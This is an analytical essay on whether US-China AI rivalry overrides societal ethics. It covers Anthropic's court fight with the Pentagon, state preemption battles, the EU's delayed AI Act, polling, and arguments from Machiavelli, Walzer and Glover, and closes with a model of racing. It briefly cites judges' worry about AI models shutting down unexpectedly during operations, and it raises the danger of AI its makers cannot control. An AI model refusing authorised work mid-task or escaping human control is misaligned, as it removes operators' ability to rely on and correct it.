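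In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law before her concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system, and by then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Once a model was running on military systems, Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or see how the military used it. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it. She set aside the designation under the sabotage law and blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

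The federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority read a 2018 law to cover anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its use, whatever the motive. They had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't use old versions forever. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes their worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. The judges also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

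Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing. The designation under the 2018 law stands for now.

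The Pentagon planned to move all its classified work off Claude by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). That month, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no effect on operations, according to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026). Palantir sells software to the Pentagon, so it has a reason to say the change went smoothly.

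### Who should set the limits

The government's strongest argument is that elected officials should decide how the military uses AI within the law, and it would hold even if Anthropic's two limits were wise. Voters can remove a president who uses autonomous weapons badly, and Congress can ban the weapons, but the public can't vote out Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. If suppliers choose which lawful missions their products may support, military policy depends on which company won the contract, and an officer planning an operation has to check the contract's terms as well as the law.

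The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* says that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier able to withhold or restrict a critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company".

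This is a good argument. It rests on democratic control of the armed forces, which is part of societal ethics, so the government was not simply setting ethics aside in making it. The argument has nothing to do with staying ahead of China, since a country with no rivals could make it too.

The argument justifies the Pentagon buying from another supplier. Anthropic accepted this. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers. But the argument does not show that a company must sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, just as elected control of the army does not oblige a particular engineer to build missiles. It gives even less support to Hegseth's order to contractors, which implied that an aircraft manufacturer should have to stop using Claude to write its payroll software.

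The government can reply that Congress, not an executive in San Francisco, should change the law on surveillance if it is out of date. That is right about how the law should develop, but until Congress acts, Anthropic still has to decide what it will take part in. The government's case was stronger than Anthropic's on control of its own systems but weaker on punishing the company for refusing.

The dispute also shows how little one company can achieve by refusing. Anthropic kept its limits, which it estimates cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but the Pentagon had other models running within about eight months. The limits will bind the armed forces only if every capable supplier insists on them or Congress passes them into law.

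### The cases compared

In this table, only rivalry between countries counts as support for the claim, and ordinary competition for customers does not.

| Case | Reason given | What else could explain it | Bearing on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google removes its weapons pledge, 2025 | Global competition; democracies should lead | Defence contracts, a new president, competitors' example | Supports it in part |
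| Hegseth's directive, 2026 | Military AI is a race | A wish to cut bureaucracy and control suppliers | Supports it, though the pressure came from a government |
| OpenAI removes its ban on military use, 2024 | Clearer rules; useful national security work | New customers | Unclear |
| Clauses about competitors in safety frameworks | Restraint by one company does little good | Fear of losing business | Unclear; most cover any developer, and a clause is only a permission |
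| OpenAI accepts "all lawful uses", 2026 | The contract keeps its main limits | A large contract that a competitor had just lost | Unclear |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, 2026 | The least careful developers would set the pace | Revenue; doubts about fixed commitments | Unclear; competition mattered, but its closest competitors are American |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, 2026 | Claude is unreliable for weapons; surveillance threatens rights | Its reputation with staff and customers | Counts against it |

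## What competition has done to laws and public wishes

A company can drop a promise on its own, but undoing a law usually takes a legislature or a court. Showing that the race has overridden societal ethics would require an example of a rule that lawmakers had passed, or that most people wanted, and that was weakened or abandoned because officials feared losing to another country. Since 2025 American officials have often cited that fear as a reason to remove rules on AI, but they have had less success in removing them.

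### Abiri's argument

Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, thinks governments make a bad bargain when they give up regulation to win the AI race. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, he calls this bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice" and sums up the thinking behind it as "win first, tidy up later". Abiri doesn't dispute that there is a race or that national security matters most. But he argues that giving up rules would make a country more secure only if the lead lasted, rules slowed developers enough to matter, and being first added more security than hurrying took away.

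On the first point, Abiri points to how fast American leads have shrunk. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the best American model was 17.5 percentage points ahead of the best Chinese one at the end of 2023 and 0.3 points ahead a year later. He concludes that a country that drops its safeguards accepts permanent risks for a temporary benefit. MMLU exaggerates the change, because two models that both get nearly everything right can't be far apart. Harder tests suggest a lead of four to nine months, which is still short.

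A short lead also supports the opposing argument, because a country that is barely ahead has little time to spend on safety. The amount of delay that rules cause therefore matters a great deal.

Abiri thinks good rules cause little delay and sometimes save time. Companies that tried out new products under supervision in the "sandbox" run by Britain's financial regulator got permission to sell about 40% faster. The median American review of a new drug took 26.6 months before 1992, when Congress began funding reviewers with fees from drug companies, and takes about 9.9 months under more recent rules. Abiri also cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's weakness in technology far more on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and restrictive immigration than on its digital regulation.

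Most of this shows that a good regulator is faster than a bad one, but not that it is faster than no regulator. A sandbox works partly by relaxing the usual rules, so the British example supports Ted Cruz's bill for waivers at least as well as it supports more oversight. A review of 9.9 months, though quick for a drug, would take longer than the whole American lead in AI. Abiri also cites the 57% of institutional investors who said that clear regulation would do most for growth, but they were talking about digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies, rather than AI.

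He concedes that bad rules are expensive. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. His evidence supports a quick review with a deadline and enough staff.

Abiri's case on security is stronger. He expects fake news and cyberattacks to be the main dangers at first, then AI that helps people make biological weapons, and eventually AI that nobody controls. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down share prices. He wants to counter such fakes with labels that record where an image came from, disclosure of how platforms choose what to show, and liability for platforms that ignore foreseeable harm.

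America's enemies don't obey American law, which is a good objection to rules that bind only American developers. A Russian intelligence unit, for example, can download a model that adds no labels. The objection doesn't apply to rules that take effect where the harm would happen. An American company that makes DNA to order can refuse a dangerous sequence, whichever country's AI designed it.

Abiri also answers people who want democracies to build AGI first so that it has democratic values. He says that without strong safeguards, others will soon copy and alter whatever the democracies build. As an example, he wrongly cites a leak of the weights of Meta's Llama 3, which Meta published itself. The first LLaMA model was the one that leaked, in March 2023. His argument doesn't depend on this example, but it is mainly a reason to guard models well, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wants America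 to build AGI first, agrees that they should be guarded.

Few people hold the position in the pure form that Abiri attacks. Dario Amodei wants both a lead in AI and compulsory safety tests, and even David Sacks would let injured people sue.

### China has rules too

China was already regulating AI more tightly than the United States in January 2025, when Sacks complained that President Biden's executive order on AI had hamstrung American companies. He said no one had asked whether China would do the same, and that it "obviously" would not.

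China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, and the government issued rules on labelling synthetic images and video that November. Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public has had to register its algorithm, pass a security assessment and uphold "core socialist values". Baidu waited about six months to release its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, while regulators completed the assessment. Regulators approved later applicants faster, some within weeks, and by March 2025 companies had registered 346 services.

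Chinese laboratories closed most of the gap with American ones while subject to these rules, even though American companies could release models without anyone's permission. This weakens the claim that an approval process loses the race, although China might have caught up sooner without the rules. The rules also apply only to services for the public, so a laboratory can keep working on its next model while it waits for approval. Much of the assessment screens for political content, and this screening protects the Communist Party more than it protects users.

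Competition may also have softened the Chinese rules. The draft of the 2023 measures required advance licences in all cases and truthful output, but the government dropped both requirements. Abiri sees this as a milder Chinese version of the same bargain. An ordinary wish for economic growth would explain the changes equally well, and because Chinese officials deliberate in private, outsiders can only infer their motives from what they publish.

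### Washington against the states

The clearest case of an American rule being dropped because of the race is the Biden order that Sacks complained about, which made developers of the largest models report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, calling its requirements onerous and a threat to American leadership in technology. But the 2024 Republican platform had already promised to repeal it, partly because the party thought it imposed left-wing ideas on AI. It was also easy to revoke, since a president can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature.

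State laws have been much harder to remove. In March 2025 Google asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models, and OpenAI warned that a patchwork of such laws could undermine America's lead. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Supporters said the country would lose the AI race to China without it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to take the moratorium out of the bill.

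Rivalry was the stated reason for the moratorium, but it did not persuade enough senators. Many Republican governors wanted to keep their own powers. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee tried to negotiate a compromise with Cruz but decided it would leave children and her state's musicians unprotected. The vote count overstates the opposition, because Cruz and others voted with the majority once they knew they had lost.

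The administration then tried to act without Congress, while some members tried again with narrower bills. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes where most of these efforts stood at the end of November, when none had become a statute.

| Step | What it would do to state AI laws | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | The Justice Department challenges them in court; states with "onerous" ones lose some broadband money | In force |
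| White House framework, March 2026 | Replace them with a "minimally burdensome national standard" | A recommendation to Congress |
| House draft, June 2026 | Bar laws on the development of AI models for three years | Its sponsors moved on to the FRONTIER Act |
| Federal Trade Commission statement, July 2026 | Treat laws like Colorado's as invalid where they conflict with federal rules | Proposed |
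| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Bar new duties for developers on transparency, audits and incident reports | Under revision |

The administration has given several reasons for overriding the states. In the first sentence of the White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025), Trump wrote that leadership in AI would bring security and "dominance across many domains". By June 2026, in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials described the same order as protection from an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime". Companies would want this protection even without competition from China.

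The July proposal had yet another motive. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reports that it specifically mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, or AI output that might lead to decisions against certain people. An administration that objects to a law for its politics, its cost and its effect on the AI race would probably still object if one of those reasons disappeared.

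Congress, meanwhile, has moved toward preempting less state law and requiring more of AI developers. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the June draft would combine a three-year preemption of state laws with a requirement that large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group still thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

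The FRONTIER Act would add independent audits and leave states free to protect minors and to set rules for people who use AI rather than develop it. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes the bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, who said it would protect Americans from catastrophe, give developers clear rules and keep the United States the global leader. He evidently thinks the country can regulate AI and still lead. On 19 November his Democratic co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed going further with "floor preemption", under which any state law more protective than the federal one would stand.

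Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Even so, in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to remain, though a federal standard has become more likely.

### Laws the states passed anyway

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the safety bill SB 1047 in 2024 after a campaign against it that invoked China. A year later he signed a lighter bill, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, days after Trump's order against state AI laws. In 2026 Connecticut passed privacy and AI laws, and lawmakers in the Midwest were considering AI audit rules that might become the country's strictest, according to Law360's *State Privacy & AI Watch*.

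Colorado, by contrast, weakened its law against algorithmic discrimination, which was the country's most ambitious when it passed in 2024. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department both sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled and before the law took effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement built around notices to consumers. EPIC, a privacy group, said the new version removed many safety and testing requirements. Federal pressure may well have contributed. But Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original, mainly because he worried about Colorado's own technology companies, which were more likely to move to Texas than to lose to Chinese competitors.

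Minnesota banned technology that turns ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued in July 2026, three months after the law passed and a few days before it took effect. The company argued that the ban violated free speech, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the Justice Department filed in support of xAI.

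In September a federal judge refused to block the law, mostly because xAI had waited so long and would not suffer irreparable harm. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes the judge's view that the balance of interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state", which wants to protect the public. xAI has appealed. A ban on fake nudes seems unlikely to make the United States fall behind China, so this looks like a dispute over speech and federal power that has little to do with the race.

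States can also use laws that are not specific to AI. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under their laws against deceptive business practices. Zweifel-Keegan's *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* summarises their main allegation, that OpenAI sold ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. The FRONTIER Act would leave such general laws in place. If the states win, a company could be punished for hurrying even though no AI regulator had told it to slow down.

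### Europe's postponement

The European Union has delayed rules it had already passed. Its AI Act of 2024 sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. Suppliers must manage the risks, keep records and ensure a person can overrule the software. Most of these duties were to take effect on 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices were to follow a year later.

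An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the first of the original dates (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The European Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were not ready. The Commission also wanted European companies to compete better. In April 2025 it had committed itself to making Europe "a global leader in Artificial Intelligence", and that summer dozens of large European companies asked for a two-year pause. Competition therefore contributed to the delay, but it was mostly commercial competition, and the unfinished standards would probably have made some delay necessary anyway.

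Because of the delay, someone whom a program unfairly rejects for a job in early 2027 will lack protections that the European Parliament voted for in 2024. But from 2 December 2026, the same amendment bans apps that make fake nudes. Europe has thus adopted much the same rule that the US Justice Department opposed in Minnesota, and it did so in a law passed to help its companies compete.

### Trump's autumn

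Trump's remarks about AI changed noticeably in about ten weeks. On 14 September 2026 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Three weeks later he set up an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026).

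In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

The November remarks are compatible if "guardrails" means light rules. The guardrails remark comes closest of all of these to the claim that rivalry overrides societal ethics, because Trump made safety conditional on not falling far behind. That condition is weaker than insisting on staying ahead whatever the consequences. But he didn't say how far behind would be too far, so it could be used to justify or reject almost any rule.

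The administration's actions are a better guide to its AI policy than Trump's remarks, and it has intervened in the industry. In June, three months before the "hoax" remark, it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models. According to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026), the department formed a task force in November to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and to serve as its main link to the Super Intelligence Force. The department also has a separate task force for challenging state AI laws.

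Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reports that an ethics group sued the administration in September for documents about what the group called a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models. If the group is right, the government has kept a good deal of control over AI while resisting laws that would make that control public. Such a regime might make models safer, but societal ethics depends on law and open debate, and citizens can't debate a review they don't know about.

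### What Americans want

Most Americans think it is at least somewhat important for their country to lead in AI, though fewer feel strongly about it than politicians' speeches suggest. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June. Of those surveyed, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34% said somewhat important, and 22% said not too or not at all important.

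Older people and Republicans care most about this. Among those aged 65 and over, 56% called it extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. The figure was 54% for Republicans and 34% for Democrats, including people who lean towards each party.

In Pew's survey, 36% thought China was ahead in AI and 12% thought the United States was, which is the reverse of what the tests show. A third weren't sure. Believing that America is behind could make people more willing to give up rules to catch up, but Pew did not ask what they would give up, and someone who calls American leadership very important might still refuse to trade any safety for it.

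In spring 2025, Gallup asked more than 3,000 adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Of those surveyed, 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to help the United States compete with China, so the organisers had no obvious reason to want this answer. But the question did not mention China, and support for the rules might fall if it did.

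An older experiment did mention China. It appears in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of a report by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe that the Centre for the Governance of AI published in January 2019. In June 2018 they surveyed 2,000 American adults, all of whom read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some read nothing more. The others also read one of three short messages:

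- A senior national security official said the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and called for using AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then rated two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

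On average, people weakly agreed with both cooperation and more military investment. Their answers on the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), and many didn't see the policies as alternatives. Still, only 29% of those who agreed with cooperation also agreed with more military investment. The call to stay ahead of China had no clear effect. Only Musk's warning did, reducing agreement with the military statement by 27%.

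That one effect could be partly luck, since the researchers compared three messages on two statements, and Hawking's similar warning did little. The experiment also can't show how race framing affects people, because even those who read no message had first read that a race was beginning. But it suggests that simply telling Americans to beat China doesn't change many minds.

Public opinion therefore leaves politicians with a choice. An official who fights state safety laws to stay ahead of China is pursuing a goal many voters support at the expense of one that far more of them support, according to Gallup's figures. This has carried little electoral risk so far because, as Smith points out, AI was rarely the headline issue in the midterm campaign.

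## Can rivalry justify setting other duties aside?

Polls can't settle whether it is wrong to put the race first, because a majority may misjudge what its country's survival requires. Political writers have argued for centuries about when a government may set ordinary duties aside to protect the state. Four of their arguments could apply to AI, but to justify the pursuit of global supremacy, an argument would have to cover a peacetime contest over technology and show why a country may seek to be ahead of everyone else, not just safe from them.

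### Reason of state

Niccolò Machiavelli stated the oldest of these arguments in his *Discourses*, which he wrote in the 1510s. He thought that when a country's safety is at stake, nobody should consider whether an action is just or unjust, kind or cruel, glorious or shameful, but only whether it saves the country's life and liberty.

Machiavelli's example is less warlike than the principle. In 321 BC the Samnites trapped a Roman army in a mountain pass and offered to release it if it submitted to a public humiliation. A Roman officer argued for accepting, because Rome could not defend itself without the army, and Machiavelli agreed. The Romans survived by giving up their standing, which a believer in supremacy would least want to lose.

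The phrase "reason of state" spread after the Italian priest Giovanni Botero used it as the title of a book in 1589. He defined it as knowledge of how to found, preserve and extend a state, but thought it was mainly about preservation. The definition applies in peacetime too. Botero believed middle-sized states last longest, because small ones tempt attackers while large ones provoke envy and grow corrupt. On that view, a bid for dominance can itself endanger the state.

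Neither writer gives a good way to tell when a country is really in danger. A ruler can invoke the country's safety to justify almost anything, including staying in power.

### Morgenthau's realism

Hans Morgenthau gave political realism its best-known modern form in *Politics Among Nations* (1948). He held that states pursue their interests, which he defined in terms of power, in peace as much as in war. His theory therefore covers a contest over technology.

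The realist Morgenthau thought a person may sacrifice himself for a principle, but a government has no right to sacrifice the people in its care. He called this "the moral principle of national survival". On this view, a president would act immorally by keeping a promise about AI if that meant losing the country. David Hendrickson explains in *In Defense of Realism* (1997) that critics attribute a different view to realists, that war is something like an earthquake, which may be awful but can't be just or unjust.

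Morgenthau also offers the best argument for why a state seeking security would pursue supremacy. Since no government can measure its rival's power exactly, it needs a margin of safety, so it aims to be stronger than its rival rather than equal. This applies especially well to AI capabilities, which are much harder to measure than a fleet of battleships. But two rivals can't both have the margin, and Morgenthau presented this problem as a reason balances of power break down. He never suggested that one side deserved to win. In later editions he warned nations against confusing their own moral aspirations with the moral law.

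He also thought prudence, the weighing of consequences, was the supreme virtue in politics. A realist should therefore want a lead in AI if it makes the country safer, and give it up if the effort to get it is more dangerous than doing without, but we can't tell from realism alone which of these is true.

### Supreme emergency

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the American philosopher Michael Walzer (1977) rejected the idea that survival excuses everything, but allowed one exception, which he called "supreme emergency", after a phrase of Winston Churchill's. Under this exception, a government may break even the rule against deliberately killing innocent people if the danger is both imminent and of "an unusual and horrifying kind". Ordinary defeat, with its lost territory and heavy indemnities, is not enough.

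Walzer's example is Britain between the summers of 1940 and 1942. Hitler was winning everywhere, a Nazi victory would have been immeasurably awful, and bombers were the only weapon Britain could use against Germany itself. They were so inaccurate that only a third of attacking crews dropped their bombs within five miles of their target, so Britain had to choose between bombing cities and hardly attacking at all. Walzer thought the British were justified in bombing cities during this period, but still guilty of killing innocent people.

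The permission soon expired. By July 1942 Churchill was saying that the Soviet and American armies had opened other ways to win. The bombing continued for almost three more years, during which it killed most of its German victims. Its defenders now argued that it would end the war sooner and with fewer deaths. Walzer rejects this argument and the similar defence of Hiroshima, because such calculations can't override people's rights when all that is at stake is "the speed or the scope of victory".

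Few of the arguments for winning the AI race describe anything like Britain in 1940. Losing the African AI market to Chinese companies, for example, would reduce the scope of an American victory. The comparison is closer for someone who expects AI to provide a decisive military advantage within a year or two and thinks China would use it to subjugate everyone else permanently. That danger would be grave enough, and perhaps imminent enough. But nobody has built a system that provides such an advantage, and Walzer says elsewhere in the book that the military preparation typical of an arms race is not by itself a threat that justifies war. He requires a manifest intent to injure, active preparation that makes the intent dangerous, and a situation in which waiting greatly increases the risk.

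Walzer did apply the idea in peacetime once. Hendrickson points out that Walzer reluctantly accepted nuclear deterrence, which rests on a threat to kill millions of innocent people. But the weapons Walzer feared already existed and could have struck within the hour. Deterrence also requires only the ability to retaliate, so it supports keeping up with a rival but not getting ahead.

A standard meant for bombing cities may be too strict for most AI policy. A government needs a much weaker reason to delay a privacy law than to kill civilians, and most of the duties that the race threatens are more like the duty to protect privacy. Walzer's later writing also leaves room for measures short of war. In his 2006 preface, he defended the embargo on Saddam Hussein's Iraq because the regime had a record of aggression and massacre. Limits on chip sales are much milder than that embargo. But hurrying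 to build an AI that its makers may not be able to control is more serious. Unlike the bomber crews, the makers don't intend to kill anyone, but they put the lives of people all over the world at risk without asking them.

In *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron raises another difficulty by asking whether our enemies could use the idea too. If fear of subjection would let American officials set safety aside, it would let Chinese officials do the same, and because they are behind, they have more reason to feel that time is running out.

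### If we don't, someone else will

In October 1945 the physicist Edward Teller wrote to his colleague Enrico Fermi that if it was possible to develop a hydrogen bomb, "it is out of our powers to prevent it". Brad Templeton and Ted Cruz have said much the same about AI.

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse that "if I don't do it, someone else will" in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", which later appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). One of his examples is a scientist who would prefer that nobody worked on chemical weapons but takes a job developing them because another scientist would otherwise do it. Another is Britain's sale of arms to South Africa under apartheid. The same excuse would justify working as a hired killer, since there will always be somebody else willing to do the job.

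Glover still took the argument seriously, because he judged actions by their consequences. If taking the job makes no difference, he saw no good reason to call it wrong. But he argued that it usually does make a difference. A scientist who refuses can do useful research instead, which the person who takes the job might not have done. A refusal on principle may also influence colleagues, and small influences can build on one another, as when each person who sells a falling currency makes the next more likely to sell. Glover called these processes spirals.

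Small harms also add up. Glover imagined 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The following week they feel guilty, so each instead takes one bean from every villager's plate. No villager would notice losing one bean, but everyone still goes hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is still responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. Similarly, if competing AI companies all cut a week from their safety tests, none of them can excuse itself by saying that the danger it added is too small to notice.

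Glover admitted that this reply has limits. A scientist with a large family, no influence and no other prospects might do more good by taking the job. He also rejected the popular question "What if everyone did that?" A country in a nuclear standoff that disarmed on that basis might be the only one to do so, and be destroyed. He had doubts about what he called the Solzhenitsyn principle, that a person should refuse to take part in a lie even if the lie prevails anyway. He admired those who live by it, but thought they could end up preserving their own integrity while other people suffered for it.

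Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model for fully autonomous weapons, and other companies' models were in place within months. The refusal looks pointless if we consider only that immediate result. On Glover's account, we should also count its effect on others, such as the employees of competing companies who publicly took Anthropic's side. Those effects are real but hard to measure, and some may have discouraged other companies from refusing.

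Glover also compared someone who doesn't vote with someone who doesn't help to push a car. He thought only the person who doesn't push is being unfair, because only that person makes the job harder for everyone else. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), course notes on the paper, points out that people who care about fairness think it is wrong not to do one's part even if nobody else has to work harder. A laboratory that hurries while its competitors are careful fails by either standard, because it benefits from their caution and puts them at a greater disadvantage for being careful.

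The excuse that others will do it anyway works best for someone whom others would immediately replace, and the United States isn't in that position. Glover's scientist is one of many applicants, and the laboratory would fill the post within weeks. If the leading American companies stopped, China would need several months to catch up, and perhaps longer without American models to learn from. Even if China eventually built the same systems, the delay may matter a great deal to the people trying to make AI safe.

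Even if a rival is certain to build a powerful AI, that only gives a country reason to make sure it can defend against it, which doesn't necessarily mean building one first. Defence might require an equally good model, or well-protected power stations and a reliable nuclear deterrent.

### A calculation with invented figures

Since prudence and Glover's argument both depend on consequences, it helps to see how the weighing would go. All the figures below are invented.

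Suppose a country that holds back faces a 5% chance of a catastrophe that ruins everyone. If there is no catastrophe, it has a 50% chance of winning. Racing raises that chance to 70%, but also raises the chance of catastrophe to 15%. The country values its own victory at 1, a catastrophe at 0, and its rival's victory at *v*, between 0 and 1.

- If it holds back, it can expect 0.95 × (0.5 + 0.5*v*), or 0.475 + 0.475*v*.
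- If it races, it can expect 0.85 × (0.7 + 0.3*v*), or 0.595 + 0.255*v*.

Racing is better only if 0.595 + 0.255*v* is greater than 0.475 + 0.475*v*. That simplifies to 0.12 > 0.22*v*, so *v* has to be below about 0.55.

This is a demanding condition. A government with *v* at 0.55 would be indifferent between a certain victory for its rival and a gamble with a 55% chance of its own victory and a 45% chance of catastrophe. On these figures, someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be almost as bad as extinction should race, but anyone who would rather accept the rival's victory than take that gamble should not.

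The answer moves a good deal if we change one figure at a time:

| Change | Race only if *v* is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.55 |
| Racing raises the chance of winning to only 60% | 0.26 |
| Racing raises the chance of winning to 80% | 0.67 |
| The country would have a 60% chance of winning anyway | 0.20 |
| Racing carries a 10% risk of catastrophe | 0.76 |
| Racing carries a 20% risk of catastrophe | 0.36 |
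| Holding back already carries a 10% risk | 0.74 |

Racing would be a mistake if it carried a risk of catastrophe above about 32%, even for a government that considered its rival's victory as bad as catastrophe. A country that is already likely to win also has less reason to race, so the claim that America is well ahead weakens the claim that it can't risk slowing down.

If both countries reason this way and race, neither gains on the other, so each is back to a 50% chance of winning. If each racer adds ten percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, that risk is now 25%. With these figures the threshold is still 0.55 whatever the rival does, so two governments that both put *v* at 0.4 will both race. Each can then expect 0.53, compared with 0.67 if neither had raced. They have taken on five times the risk and are no more likely to win. This is the prisoner's dilemma that the racing models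 describe.

The result is harsher if one reckless country is enough to create all the danger, as in the RAND model. A country whose rival is already racing should then join in even if it only slightly prefers to win. This is the strongest form of the argument that others will do it anyway. It depends on the assumption that a second racer adds nothing to the danger, and Glover's bandits could have used a similar assumption to excuse themselves.

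The calculation so far leaves out people outside the rival countries. A Brazilian who doesn't much mind which superpower wins has a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe if the United States holds back and an 85% chance if it races, and gets nothing in return for the added risk. Walzer would object to the whole calculation on these grounds. He called it "godlike" to add up the expected deaths on each side and kill innocent people because the total came out lower. Expected values are useful for checking the claim that a race is plainly worth the risk, but they don't show that anyone has the right to impose that risk on others.

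### Whether it matters who wins

People who want a democratic lead in AI believe that *v* is low, and not only for Americans. They claim that the world as a whole would be better off with such a lead. Walzer's 2006 preface makes a good argument for part of this claim. In July 1945, during the Potsdam conference, British voters removed Churchill, and Clement Attlee took his seat opposite Stalin. Walzer calls the ability to defeat a powerful leader the crucial test of a democratic constitution. He adds that genuine democracies have not murdered their own citizens on a mass scale, though their record abroad is "less satisfactory".

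That qualification matters to most of the people the winner would affect, since they would be foreigners. A Kenyan can't vote out an American president but would still have some protection, because American voters, courts and journalists sometimes restrain their government's conduct abroad, and China has no equivalent. The moral difference between an American and a Chinese victory is therefore real, but smaller for a Kenyan than for a citizen of either country.

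How low *v* should be also depends on what China could do with a lead. Dario Amodei has written that Chinese developers could be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) accepts that the United States should not stop developing AI while China continues, but objects that Amodei skips several steps. A lead on a test gives a country military power only if it produces a specific ability that the other side can't counter, and drones also need minerals, factories and trained crews. Stefan Bauschard also asks why we should expect the United States to still control an AI powerful enough to make those limits irrelevant. This is a good question for anyone who treats losing control of AI and the danger from China as separate problems.

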